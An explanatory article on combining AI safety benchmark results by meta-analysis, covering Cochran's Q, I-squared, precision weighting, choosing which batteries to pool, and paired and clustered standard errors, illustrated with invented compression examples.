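# Pooling safety results across test batteries: Cochran's Q, I-squared and leave-one-battery-out analysis

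## What a pooled safety estimate is and why test batteries disagree

A pooled safety estimate is a weighted average, across several tests, of how one change to an AI system affects its safety. The change may be a new round of training, a different system prompt, or compression, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Evaluators usually run more than one safety benchmark on the original and changed systems, and the results often differ. Deciding whether to average those results, and how far to trust the average, is a problem in meta-analysis, the branch of statistics that combines results from separate studies.

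A battery is a set of test items, usually one benchmark, that yields one safety result. Suppose a model gives unsafe responses to 10% of a battery's items before a change and 13% after it. The battery's effect is the difference between the two rates, measured in percentage points (pp). Here it is 3 pp, which is easily confused with the relative increase of 30%. The number of batteries in the average is k.

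Every measured effect contains some random error, because a battery has a limited number of items and a different selection of equally suitable items would have given a slightly different rate. The standard error is the expected size of that error. An estimate falls within one standard error of the true value about two times in three, and within 1.96 standard errors about 95% of the time, so the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

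In an invented example, a developer compresses a chat model and compares the copy with the original on five batteries (k = 5). They cover harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's refusals), social bias, truthfulness, and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy). An "unsafe" response is whatever the battery counts as a failure, such as complying with a harmful request or giving a false answer. The effect is the increase in unsafe responses, so a positive number means the compressed copy did worse.

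| Battery (invented data) | Effect (pp) | Standard error (pp) | 95% interval (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.6 to 2.6 |
| Jailbreaks | 6.0 | 1.5 | 3.1 to 8.9 |
| Bias | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.9 to 1.9 |
| Truthfulness | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 to 3.5 |
| Sycophancy | 2.0 | 1.2 | −0.4 to 4.4 |

The numbers in the table are made up, but the design is ordinary. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), for example, tested compressed models on harmful-request refusal, jailbreaks, truthfulness and bias. Four of the five intervals in the table include zero, so each of those four batteries, taken alone, is compatible with compression having done no harm. Yet all five estimates are positive. Pooling is attractive here because an average over five batteries has less random error than any one of them.

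### Random error and heterogeneity

Effects of 0.5 pp and 6.0 pp look very different, but some spread would appear even if compression did the same damage everywhere. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with copies that used 8 bits per parameter, a compression so mild that it barely altered the probabilities the models assigned to reference text. Even so, an automated judge gave a different label to between 3% and 10% of the replies. The changes ran in both directions and largely cancelled out. No model's rate of harmful output moved by more than 1.2 pp, and every interval included zero.

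Heterogeneity is variation in the true effects, beyond random error. Longer batteries reduce random error but not heterogeneity. The 4-bit copies in Kaya's study seem to be an example. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content 6.2 pp more often than the original when the tester had supplied the opening words of a compliant reply (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8), but complied 2.3 pp less often on a different set of jailbreak prompts with no such opening (−6.5 to 2.0). The intervals do not overlap, so random error is a poor explanation for the gap.

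One change to a model can have different true effects on different batteries because safety benchmarks measure different things. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models, using a method from psychometrics that infers underlying traits from answers to individual items. Three factors explained most of the variance between models: refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. A compression that loosens refusals need not make a model less truthful by the same number of percentage points.

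Comparisons between models are consistent with this. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that the average correlation among safety benchmarks was almost 0.3 lower than among capability benchmarks, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found almost no agreement in how four benchmarks ranked 11 models, although the task domains within one of the four, AgentDojo, did agree with one another. This is indirect evidence about the effects of compression, because two batteries could rank models quite differently and still measure the same damage. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) summarises more direct evidence from Hong and colleagues, who tested compressed models on fairness, toxicity, robustness and other dimensions of trustworthiness and found that the effects of compression varied significantly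 from one dimension to another.

Faulty measurement can also cause heterogeneity. An archived edition of the handbook from Cochrane, the international network that produces systematic reviews of health care, separates random error from systematic error, which would make repeated runs of the same study wrong on average. Kaya found a large systematic error in an automated judge, which detected harm in 21.1% of one model's replies when human labels put the figure at 38.3%. Much of the gap came from replies that a length limit had cut off. A standard error does not account for systematic error. If five batteries use five judges that make different errors, their effects may differ for that reason alone, and the difference will be included in the heterogeneity statistics. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's current handbook,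 warn that the two sources of heterogeneity can be very difficult to tell apart in medical trials. There is little reason to expect this to be easier with benchmarks.

### Common-effect and random-effects models

The common-effect model assumes that every battery has the same true effect, which the pooled average estimates. In the example, there would be one true increase in unsafe responses, and the five estimates would differ from it only because of random error. Pooling the batteries would then be like adding items to a single test.

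The random-effects model allows the true effects to differ between batteries and treats them as draws from a distribution. The pooled estimate is an estimate of that distribution's mean, and tau is its standard deviation. The model can seem odd because nobody picks benchmarks at random from a set of possible benchmarks. Deeks and colleagues interpret the distribution as representing our ignorance about why the effects differ, by treating the differences as if they were random.

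The two models are the same when tau is zero. Otherwise they estimate different quantities, and the random-effects interval is wider because it includes uncertainty from the spread between batteries.

Some statisticians use the common-effect calculation without assuming that the batteries share one true effect. The result then summarizes only the batteries in hand. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity*, point out that the vocabulary has become confusing, because "fixed-effect model" is another name for the common-effect model, while the plural "fixed-effects model" allows the effects to differ. Using the calculation without the assumption is defensible, but it gives up most of what an evaluator wants from the estimate, since an average of five different effects need not apply to a sixth battery, or even to any of the five.

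### From field trials to I-squared

In 1904, Karl Pearson produced what appears to be the first meta-analysis of clinical results, according to *From gambling to astronomy*, a history in the James Lind Library. He combined data on typhoid inoculation among soldiers in various parts of the British Empire, and found the results so irregular that he called for a proper experiment.

The formal theory came from farming. According to a biographical memoir from the National Academies Press, Frank Yates persuaded William Cochran to leave Cambridge in 1934 for a post at the Rothamsted agricultural research station. Researchers there faced much the same problem as a safety evaluator with several benchmarks. *The analysis of groups of experiments* (Yates and Cochran, 1938) describes the problem as summarising trials of the same or similar treatments at several places or in several years. A fertiliser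 that works in one county, for example, may do little in another. Cochran had already supplied a formal random-effects framework in *Problems arising in the analysis of a series of similar experiments* (1937).

In *The combination of estimates from different experiments*, Cochran (1954) examined how to choose the weights. He limited the paper to what he called one of the simpler aspects of the problem, where experimental methods are uniform enough for every experiment to estimate the same quantity. This restriction is easy to forget when software applies the formulas in a single function call.

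Medical researchers began using these methods widely in the 1970s and disagreed about how to handle heterogeneity. In 1986 Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird gave them simple approximate formulas for Cochran's random-effects model. Richard Peto, a British medical statistician, objected to treating variation in effects as random and preferred to estimate a weighted average of the effects without that assumption. The dispute is still not fully settled, and Deeks and colleagues make no universal recommendation.

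Cochran's Q measures disagreement between studies by adding up the squared deviations of the effects from their average, but it depends on the number of studies. Tau, another measure, depends on the units of the effect. To avoid both problems, Higgins and Thompson proposed I-squared in *Quantifying heterogeneity in a meta-analysis* (2002). It estimates the share of the observed variation that is due to heterogeneity rather than random error. Higgins and López-López (2025) report in *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis* that *Nature* ranked the 2003 paper promoting the index as the twentieth most cited of the century. They add that people often misread I-squared as the absolute amount of heterogeneity.

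### Weighting each battery by its precision

The simplest way to combine the five invented effects is to add them up and divide by five, which gives 2.2 pp. When experiments differ in precision, though, Cochran observed that an investigator may wonder whether a weighted mean would do better. The usual choice is inverse-variance weighting. Each battery's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, and the pooled estimate is

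pooled estimate = sum of (weight × effect) / sum of weights.

Squaring the standard error makes a battery's weight proportional to its amount of data, other things being equal. Quadrupling the number of items halves the standard error, which quadruples the weight. Under the common-effect model, these weights also give the pooled estimate the smallest standard error that any weighted average of the five estimates can have.

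| Battery | Weight (1/SE²) | Share of total weight | Weight × effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1.563 | 27% | 1.56 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.444 | 8% | 2.67 |
| Bias | 2.041 | 36% | 1.02 |
| Truthfulness | 1.000 | 17% | 1.50 |
| Sycophancy | 0.694 | 12% | 1.39 |
| Total | 5.742 | 100% | 8.14 |

Dividing 8.14 by 5.742 gives a common-effect average of 1.42 pp. Its standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total weight, or 0.417 pp. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.82 pp, on either side of the average, from 0.60 to 2.24 pp. This interval excludes zero, unlike the individual intervals for four of the five batteries.

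The weighted average of 1.42 pp is more precise than the simple mean of 2.2 pp, which has a standard error of 0.48 pp. But the weights depend only on precision. The bias battery gets more than four times the weight of the jailbreak battery because its standard error is smaller, regardless of how serious a successful jailbreak is. This would not matter if all five true effects were equal, because both averages would estimate the same quantity. If the true effects differ, the two averages estimate different quantities, and what the weighted average estimates depends on the batteries' standard errors.

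### How well 1.42 pp describes the batteries

The pooled average of 1.42 pp is close to the 1.5 pp effect measured on the truthfulness battery but far below the 6.0 pp measured on the jailbreak battery. The jailbreak result is about four times the average and 3.1 standard errors above it. If the true effect on that battery were 1.42 pp, random error would produce a miss at least this large about twice in a thousand tries. With five batteries, the chance of at least one such miss rises to roughly one in a hundred, which is still low enough to make a single common effect hard to believe. The whole pooled interval also lies below the jailbreak battery's interval, which starts at 3.1 pp.

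For the bias battery, the average errs in the other direction, though the evidence is weaker. The average of 1.42 pp is nearly three times the measured effect of 0.5 pp, but it lies inside the battery's interval, so random error could account for the gap. The average is still a poor measure of damage to the model's handling of social bias, because much of it comes from jailbreak prompts, which hold 8% of the weight but supply a third of the total in the last column of the table (2.67 of 8.14).

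Averages of real results can hide more than this. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* also describes a study by Hua and colleagues of 50 compressed models on 13 bias benchmarks, in which aggregate bias scores changed by −1.1% to +1.6% while asymmetries between demographic groups reached 18.6%. Deeks and colleagues warn that when true effects differ, a common-effect average may describe an effect that exists in no population, with an interval that is too narrow. In the invented case, the interval of 0.60 to 2.24 pp measures uncertainty about one shared effect, assuming one exists, and not the range of damage across the batteries. The jailbreak result lies far outside it.

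## Deciding which batteries belong in one average

A low Cochran's Q is not enough reason to pool batteries, because Q only compares the sizes of their effects, and different kinds of damage can be the same size. Without the jailbreak battery, the effects in the invented example run from 0.5 to 2.0 pp, a spread that random error could easily produce. Q for those four batteries would be low, although they test harmful requests, social bias, truthfulness and sycophancy. Q can also be low because the batteries are too few or too short to reveal a real difference, which is why Deeks and colleagues warn against reading a non-significant result as evidence of agreement.

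Averaging can still be reasonable when Q is high. Critics of meta-analysis often complain that it mixes apples and oranges. Deeks and colleagues accept the complaint when apples and oranges are of interest in themselves, but not when the question is about fruit. For example, trials of different drugs from one class can reasonably go into one average if the question is how well the class works. Similarly, an evaluator can average across batteries to learn how much compression raises unsafe responses across a stated set of harms, but that average would not show whether the compressed copy still resists jailbreaks.

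The choice of batteries therefore comes before any statistic. Cochrane's standards require reviewers to pool only studies that are similar enough to give a clinically meaningful answer, but set no numerical cutoff for similarity. Researchers interviewed for *Meta-analysis, complexity, and heterogeneity* generally had no defined threshold either and decided case by case. An evaluator can still ask, in order, what decision the average serves, whether every battery scores a harm relevant to that decision, whether "safer" is the same direction on all of them, and whether the batteries are the whole set of interest or a sample from a larger one.

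### The decision behind the average

The right batteries to include depend on the decision. An engineer choosing between two compression settings mostly needs to know which does less damage overall, so a broad mix of batteries may serve well. A company deciding whether to release the compressed copy needs to know about the failures its own users would meet. A social bias battery is central if the product screens job applications, but may have little to do with the decision if the product completes code. Including it in that case would dilute the effects that matter.

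### Whether each battery measures a relevant harm

A benchmark's name is a weak guide to what it measures. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) applied an item response model to the results of 100 language models on 16 benchmarks, without specifying which benchmarks were meant to measure safety. The analysis produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. Scores on BBQ, a test of social stereotyping, correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and hardly at all with safety. Scores on WMDP, which are higher for models with less dangerous knowledge, correlated at −0.89 with reasoning. If compression weakens a model's reasoning, its WMDP score could improve and its BBQ score could fall without any change in its willingness to do harm. All 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

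Even one benchmark can combine several traits. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the responses of 81 models to 398 items from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The best statistical model with a single trait predicted withheld responses with an error (log-loss) of 0.322. The error fell to 0.258 with separate traits for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The copyright items differed most from the others, probably because reproducing a song lyric depends on what a model has memorised. Compression that erased some of that memory could therefore look like an improvement in safety.

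Fonseca Rivera and colleagues examined how far such differences extend across a suite of eight benchmarks. They sent each of 5,255 prompts once to every available model and estimated a trait score for each model on each benchmark. They then looked for common factors in the results of the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three 77%. Two factors were best by some statistical criteria and three by others, but a single factor fitted badly.

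The groupings also did not match the benchmarks' labels. Five of the eight benchmarks nominally test refusal of harmful requests, but only three of those (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark) belonged to the factor for refusal strictness. Do-Not-Answer grouped with TruthfulQA, and AdvBench grouped with a benchmark of health questions. AdvBench and the health benchmark are the only two that score replies by text matching, so their common factor may partly reflect the scoring method.

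Correlations across models help identify which batteries might belong in one average. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, whose trait scores correlate at 0.89, are good candidates. But pooling concerns changes within a model, and compression could still affect scores on the two batteries differently.

Another way to compare benchmarks is by how they rank models. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) tested 26 small language models, none with more than 4 billion parameters, on five benchmark suites. The rankings varied from suite to suite. For example, Gemma 2 2B did well on HarmBench, BBQ and AirBench, but a Llama 3.2 model ranked first on Simple Safety Tests.

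Scoring accounts for some of the instability. On most of these suites, an automated judge gives 1 to a safe reply, 0 to a harmful one and 0.5 to one that is neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. In a comparison of 16 of the models, GPT-4o, acting as the judge, gave 0.5 to 55% of HarmBench replies but only 6% of replies to Simple Safety Tests. Shaik and colleagues recalculated the rankings with the ambiguous replies counted as safe, as harmful or as something in between, and with them left out. The gap between a model's best and worst rank averaged 7.4 places on HarmBench and 0.75 on Simple Safety Tests.

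Ambiguous scores were more common when the output was incoherent or off topic. A model damaged by compression may produce gibberish where it used to give a harmful answer, which would raise its score on that item from 0 to 0.5 and count as an improvement. Larger models had far fewer ambiguous replies on AirBench, so this problem is probably worst with small models.

Some evaluators measure text quality as a shortcut instead of running safety tests. Kadadekar checked this shortcut on 51 combinations of model and compression format, drawn from six models. For all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. We would expect mixed signs if the relationship were weak or absent, because two unrelated measures would show the same sign in all six models only about 3% of the time. The mixed signs therefore do not necessarily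 mean that the relationship reverses between models.

The individual results are stronger evidence. In nine combinations, quality held steady or improved while refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 pp. One compressed copy of Mistral 7B lost 0.3 pp on a quality measure and 12.3 pp on refusal. Averaging the two equally would give a loss of about 6 pp, about half the actual drop in refusal. A quality benchmark therefore does not belong in a safety average, and a correlation between two measures in one model is a poor reason to treat them as interchangeable in another.

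### Which direction counts as safer

A higher score is better on some batteries and worse on others. A jailbreak battery usually measures the share of attacks that succeed, while BBQ measures the share of correct answers. The analyst has to convert the results to a common direction before averaging, as the invented example does by counting unsafe responses throughout. If the analyst forgets to flip a sign, a decline in safety is counted as an improvement.

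Two goals can still conflict when every effect is signed so that positive means worse. In a new invented example, a developer retrains a model to be more cautious. Its compliance with harmful requests falls from 14% to 6%, but its refusal of harmless requests (over-refusal) rises from 10% to 17%. If both outcomes count as failures, the effects are −8 pp and +7 pp. With a standard error of 1.5 pp for each, the average is −0.5 pp, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 1.6 pp. An evaluator who had agreed to accept an increase of up to 2 pp would pass the model as no worse than before, even though on 1,000 prompts of each kind it now refuses 80 more harmful requests and 70 more harmless ones.

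Q would be very high here because the two effects are far apart relative to their standard errors. It is less reliable at detecting smaller opposing changes. If the effects were −2 and +2 pp with the same standard errors, random error alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time, so a test at the usual 5% level would not detect the conflict.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found this conflict in real models. They scored OR-Bench-Hard, a test of over-refusal, so that answering a harmless request counted as good. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on it, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. The mean correlation among the three benchmarks was −0.18. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raised it to 0.78, and 25 well-chosen prompts then reproduced the models' ranking on the three-benchmark average more accurately, with a correlation of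 0.96 instead of 0.79.

Reversing the score makes the average statistically coherent, but the average then measures how strict a model is, so refusing a harmless request raises it. That may be useful for describing a model, but few evaluators would want it as a measure of safety. If the decision depends on both harmful compliance and over-refusal, it is better to report them separately.

The same cancellation can happen inside one battery. XSTest mixes prompts that a model should refuse with harmless prompts that look dangerous. Ai2 found that XSTest scores were split between the safety and reasoning dimensions. An evaluator can avoid this by treating the two kinds of prompt as separate batteries.

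### A complete set or a sample

Suppose a company's release decision depends only on the five batteries named in its policy. The only uncertainty in their average then comes from random error within each battery. If the five instead stand for a wider class, such as all the jailbreaks that users might try, they are a sample, and the spread between them adds to the uncertainty about the class. The random-effects model is meant for this second case.

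The benchmarks in an evaluation are seldom a representative sample. Evaluators tend to choose well-known, public ones that are easy to score, and several may test nearly the same behaviour. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that an unweighted average gives extra influence to any behaviour that several similar benchmarks measure. For example, adding SORRY-Bench to a set that already contains HarmBench increases the influence of refusal strictness, even though the weighting formula stays the same.

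Easy batteries can also get more weight in the average, because a pass rate near 100% has a smaller standard error. Stewart and colleagues found that models passed 92% to 94% of items on average in three of the HELM Safety suite's four datasets on refusing harm, compared with 67% on HarmBench. Other things being equal, a battery with a pass rate of 93% gets more than three times the inverse-variance weight of one with a pass rate of 67% and the same number of items. This extra weight alone doesn't justify excluding an easy battery from a test for damage, because a model that passes almost every item has plenty of room to get worse. But the evaluator should decide whether easy prompts are the ones that matter.

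### One average, several, or none

The main objection to mixed averages is that they conceal distinct harms. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) calls validity across safety benchmarks ill-posed because the benchmarks do not measure one underlying competence. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) estimated the reliability of a four-benchmark composite at 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879, and concluded that it was too uncertain to base a deployment decision on.

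Defenders of averages can reply that a release is a yes-or-no decision, so somebody has to combine the results. Without an explicit average, a manager may combine them by instinct, using unwritten weights. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that any combined score involves a choice about how to value different outcomes, but so does an informal judgement. Stewart and colleagues, though critical of composites, accept that they can rank models by overall safety, which is sometimes enough. Ai2 found that a benchmark's plain average did slightly better than its own multidimensional method at ranking models by their predicted performance on unseen items.

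An evaluator can decide whether to accept a model without averaging across types of harm, for example by rejecting it if any type worsened by more than an agreed amount. The need for a decision is therefore a weaker argument for pooling than the precision it adds. One compromise is to pool batteries that measure the same type of harm and keep different types separate.

| Harm type (invented data) | Batteries | Common-effect average (pp) | 95% interval (pp) |
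|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | Harmful requests, jailbreaks | 2.1 | 0.7 to 3.5 |
| Inaccuracy | Truthfulness, sycophancy | 1.7 | 0.2 to 3.2 |
| Social bias | Bias | 0.5 | −0.9 to 1.9 |

The grouped results are more informative than the single average of 1.42 pp because they show evidence of damage in two types of harm and an inconclusive result for bias. But the two batteries in the first row, which average 2.1 pp, still differ by 5 pp, nearly three times the standard error of the difference. This may be because jailbreaks test resistance to manipulation as well as willingness to help with harm, and compression may affect these differently.

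Reporting a profile, with a separate result for each battery, would show the jailbreak effect clearly, but with lower precision and more false alarms. If compression had changed nothing, five independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one significant result about 23% of the time. A profile therefore needs its own decision rule to prevent readers from picking out the worst number.

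### Why the rule must come before the results

Five batteries allow 26 choices of two or more to average. In the example, the lowest common-effect average is 0.7 pp (−0.3 to 1.7), from harmful requests and bias, and the highest is 3.6 pp (1.7 to 5.4), from jailbreaks and sycophancy. An analyst who had seen the results could choose either pair for its average and then invent a plausible reason for the choice. They could say that harmful requests and bias might represent ordinary use, or that jailbreaks and sycophancy both involve pressure from the user.

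Deeks and colleagues likewise note that almost any medical trial differs from the others in some way, so it is always easy to find a reason to exclude an awkward result. They advise against excluding studies because of their results, and recommend showing the analysis with and without an outlier. Similarly, planning the groups in advance keeps an analyst from moving the jailbreak battery into its own group after seeing its effect.

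The evaluator should write down an inclusion rule before running the tests, preferably in a dated public record. A useful rule names the decision the average will inform, the types of harm, and the batteries assigned to each type. It also specifies whether higher scores mean safer or less safe behavior, which judge scores the replies, how ambiguous or incomplete replies are treated, and which faults disqualify a battery.

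Sometimes the rule has to change. Gringras registered four benchmarks in advance, then realised that the items chosen to measure sycophancy did not test a safety property. He added a different sycophancy benchmark in an addendum and kept the original items as a control. He based the change on the content of the items, which readers can check. A faulty judge is an equally good reason to remove a battery, if the evaluator has checked the judges on all the batteries and not just the one with the inconvenient result.

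## Calculating each battery's effect and its uncertainty

After running the batteries that the inclusion rule names, an analyst must turn each battery's item results into an effect and a standard error. The standard error determines the battery's weight in the average. It also affects Cochran's Q, which divides each squared deviation by the squared standard error. If every standard error is half its correct size, Q is four times too large. A mistake at this stage can look like heterogeneity or hide real heterogeneity.

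### Using the same items before and after the change

Evaluators normally give the same items to the original and the changed model. Let n be the number of items, b the number that turned from safe to unsafe, and c the number that turned from unsafe to safe. The effect is

effect = (b − c) / n.

To get its variance, score each item +1 if it turned unsafe, −1 if it turned safe and 0 if it stayed the same. The effect is the mean of these scores. Both +1 and −1 have a square of 1, so the mean squared score is (b + c)/n. Subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance of a single score, and dividing by n gives the variance of the effect:

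variance = [b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n².

The standard error is the square root. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, derive the same variance for comparing a language model with a compressed copy. Here is an invented battery of 500 items:

| | Unsafe after | Safe after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe before | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe before | 25 | 425 | 450 |
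| Total | 65 | 435 | 500 |

With b = 25 and c = 10, the effect is 15/500, or 3.0 pp. The variance is (35 − 0.45)/250,000, which gives a standard error of 1.18 pp and a 95% interval from 0.7 to 5.3 pp.

Suppose the analyst ignores the pairing and treats the unsafe rates of 10% and 13% as coming from two independent samples. Each rate p then has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the square root of the summed variances gives a standard error of 2.02 pp for the difference. The interval becomes −1.0 to 7.0 pp, which includes zero.

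The unpaired standard error is larger because it includes variation in the difficulty of the sampled items, which mostly cancels when both models answer the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that pairing helps whenever two models tend to fail on the same items. In the table, the correlation between the two models' results is 0.66. Kübler and colleagues estimate that for a typical compressed model, the unpaired method overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. The overstatement in the invented battery is smaller, but it would still cut Q to about a third of its correct value if it affected every battery.

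As Kaya found with 8-bit copies, results on individual items can change without a clear change in the overall rate. When Kübler and colleagues ran an unchanged Llama 3.1 8B model a second time on 25,282 capability items, 1.3% of the item scores changed, because tiny rounding differences can alter a model's output. Overall accuracy changed by only 0.02 pp. With a 4-bit copy, 12.6% of the scores changed and accuracy fell by 1.7 pp.

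Published evaluations often give only the two rates. With rates of 10% and 13% on 500 items, b − c is 15, but b + c could be anything from 15 to 115, so the standard error could be anything from 0.76 to 2.14 pp. Hirji and Fagerland (2011), in *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data*, recover the missing counts from the p-value of McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results. In their example, 70% of one group of 60 patients died, against 50% of their matched partners, with a p-value of 0.023. The only counts that fit those figures are 20 pairs in one direction and 8 in the other, which give a standard error of 8.4 pp. Without a p-value or the item results, the analyst has to use the unpaired standard error. It is usually too large, which makes the interval conservative but also makes a low Q weaker evidence that the batteries agree.

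One of the tests in Kübler and colleagues' paper adds up b and c over all the batteries instead of calculating a separate effect for each. This weights each battery by its number of items, and the totals can't be used to measure how much the batteries disagree.

### Percentage points or odds ratios

Whether batteries disagree depends partly on the scale used to measure the effect. One scale is the difference between two rates, which medical statisticians call the risk difference. The main alternative is the odds ratio, which is the odds of an unsafe response after the change divided by the odds before it. The odds are the probability of an unsafe response divided by the probability of a safe one. Analysts usually pool the logarithm of the odds ratio, so that doubling and halving the odds count as equal and opposite effects.

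Suppose compression multiplies the odds by 1.5 on every battery. A battery that starts at 2% unsafe rises to about 3%, an effect of 1 pp. A battery that starts at 40% rises to 50%, an effect of 10 pp. The effects have no heterogeneity as log odds ratios but differ tenfold in percentage points. Conversely, a uniform rise of 3 pp is an odds ratio of 2.6 for the battery starting at 2% and 1.13 for the one starting at 40%.

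Medical data suggest that effects measured in percentage points (risk differences) show heterogeneity more often than ratio measures do. Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, recalculated 64,929 Cochrane meta-analyses on different scales. I-squared was 0% for 48% of the risk differences, compared with about 56% of the ratio measures. In about 10% of the meta-analyses, the test based on Q was significant for the risk difference but not for a ratio measure, while the reverse was true in about 1%. Zhao and colleagues treat this only as supporting evidence, because I-squared is very uncertain, particularly with few studies or rare events.

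The scale should still suit the decision. Decision margins are usually in percentage points, because a company can weigh 10 extra harmful replies per 1,000 requests against the benefits of compression. An odds ratio of 1.5 could mean 10 extra replies per 1,000 or 100, depending on the starting rate. When starting rates vary widely, though, the analysis is worth repeating with log odds ratios. If much of the heterogeneity disappears, different starting rates probably explain it.

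Paired data have two odds ratios, which can differ greatly. The marginal odds ratio compares the overall rates, as in the examples above. The conditional odds ratio is b/c, which uses only the items that changed.

| Effect in the invented 500-item battery | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 3.0 pp | 0.7 to 5.3 pp |
| Marginal odds ratio | 1.34 | 1.07 to 1.69 |
| Conditional odds ratio | 2.5 | 1.2 to 5.2 |

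The conditional odds ratio is easy to calculate, since the standard error of its logarithm is the square root of 1/b + 1/c. But it measures a different effect from the marginal odds ratio, and mixing the two in one average would create heterogeneity even among batteries with the same underlying effect.

### Batteries with few or no changes

The paired formula fails when almost no items change. If none of 500 items changes, the standard error is zero and the battery's weight is infinite. If one item turns unsafe, the effect and the standard error are both 0.2 pp, which gives the battery a weight of 25, more than four times the total weight of the five batteries in the running example. A sample of 500 items is too small to justify that weight, because even if none turns unsafe, the true share of items that would turn unsafe could be as high as 0.6%.

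When counts are small, a battery's effect is also linked to its weight. A battery that by chance shows few newly unsafe items gets both a low effect and a low standard error, so it gets more weight and pulls the average towards zero.

Odds ratios do not solve the problem, because the conditional odds ratio is zero, infinite or undefined when b or c is zero. Cochrane notes that studies with no events provide no information about a ratio. Friedrich, Adhikari and Beyene point out that medical reviews include such trials when they use risk differences but exclude them when they use ratios. Switching between the two measures can therefore change which batteries are included in the average.

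The traditional fix is to add half a count to each cell. Efthimiou (2019) warns that this can bias an inverse-variance average, and that risk-difference methods perform poorly when events are rare. In the 500-item battery with no changes, adding 0.5 to both b and c gives a standard error of 0.2 pp, so the battery would still dominate the pooled average. Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2009), in *Why add anything to nothing?*, consider the arcsine difference, which transforms each rate so that its variance depends almost entirely on the number of items. It works with zero counts, but few people could set a decision margin in its units. A simpler option is to weight the batteries by number of items instead of estimated standard error, and to report the counts for any battery where few or no items changed.

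When the original model's unsafe rate is near 100%, compression has little room to make it worse. If the model already fails 98% of a jailbreak battery, compression can add at most 2 percentage points. The effect would be small because of this limit, and Q would include its difference from the other batteries as heterogeneity.

### Related items and repeated answers

The paired formula assumes that the items are independent, but in safety batteries they often aren't. For example, a jailbreak battery may combine 50 harmful requests with 10 jailbreak templates to make 500 items. A model that starts complying with a request in one template is more likely to comply with it in others, so the 500 items carry less information than 500 unrelated ones.

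A clustered standard error accounts for related items by grouping them into clusters. For each cluster, we sum the differences between its items' scores (+1, −1 or 0) and the overall effect. We then square these totals, add them together, take the square root and divide by n.

Suppose that in the 500-item battery the 25 newly unsafe items came from five requests and the 10 newly safe items came from two, with five items per request. The effect is still 3.0 pp, but the clustered standard error is 2.61 pp instead of 1.18 pp, and the interval runs from −2.1 to 8.1 pp. If five batteries had the same true effect and all their standard errors were too small by this factor, Q would average about 20 instead of 4, and the analyst would probably conclude that the batteries disagreed.

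The effect of clustering varies a lot between real benchmarks. Miller found that it made the standard error 3.05 times larger on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, and 1.88 times larger on MGSM, which translates each maths problem into several languages, but only 1.10 times larger on RACE-H, another reading test. These are standard errors for one model's score, and clustering may have less effect on the difference between a model and its copy. The Python library *evalci* (2026) implements paired and clustered comparisons. For comparing more than two models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) gives a single random-effects model that reproduces Miller's formulas when there are only two.

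Repeated answers to the same item are also a cluster. An evaluator who asks each of 500 questions five times has 500 independent items, not 2,500. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each item first, then calculating the standard error across items. Repeats reduce the error with diminishing returns. In his example, where item difficulty is spread evenly between impossible and trivial, two answers per item cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the choice of items still contributes error.

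In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether AI agents make forbidden tool calls, running each configuration three times. They acknowledge that their significance test treated the runs as independent and so understated the standard errors. When they kept one random run per configuration, 13 of the 16 significant differences remained significant. This check also discarded two thirds of the data, so lower precision may explain why some of the other three did not.

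Overdispersion means that results vary more than independent draws with a single success rate would. If each item is an independent draw with one answer, differences in item difficulty do not cause overdispersion, but they do when the analyst counts repeated answers to the same items, because a model may succeed nearly every time on some items and almost never on others. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measures the error from ignoring these differences, using 16 models that attempted coding problems five times each. Predictions that assumed the same pass rate for every problem missed the share of problems a model would solve all five times by about 34 percentage points. A beta-binomial model, which lets the pass rate vary between problems, missed by about 1 percentage point, but it was tested on the same runs used to fit it.

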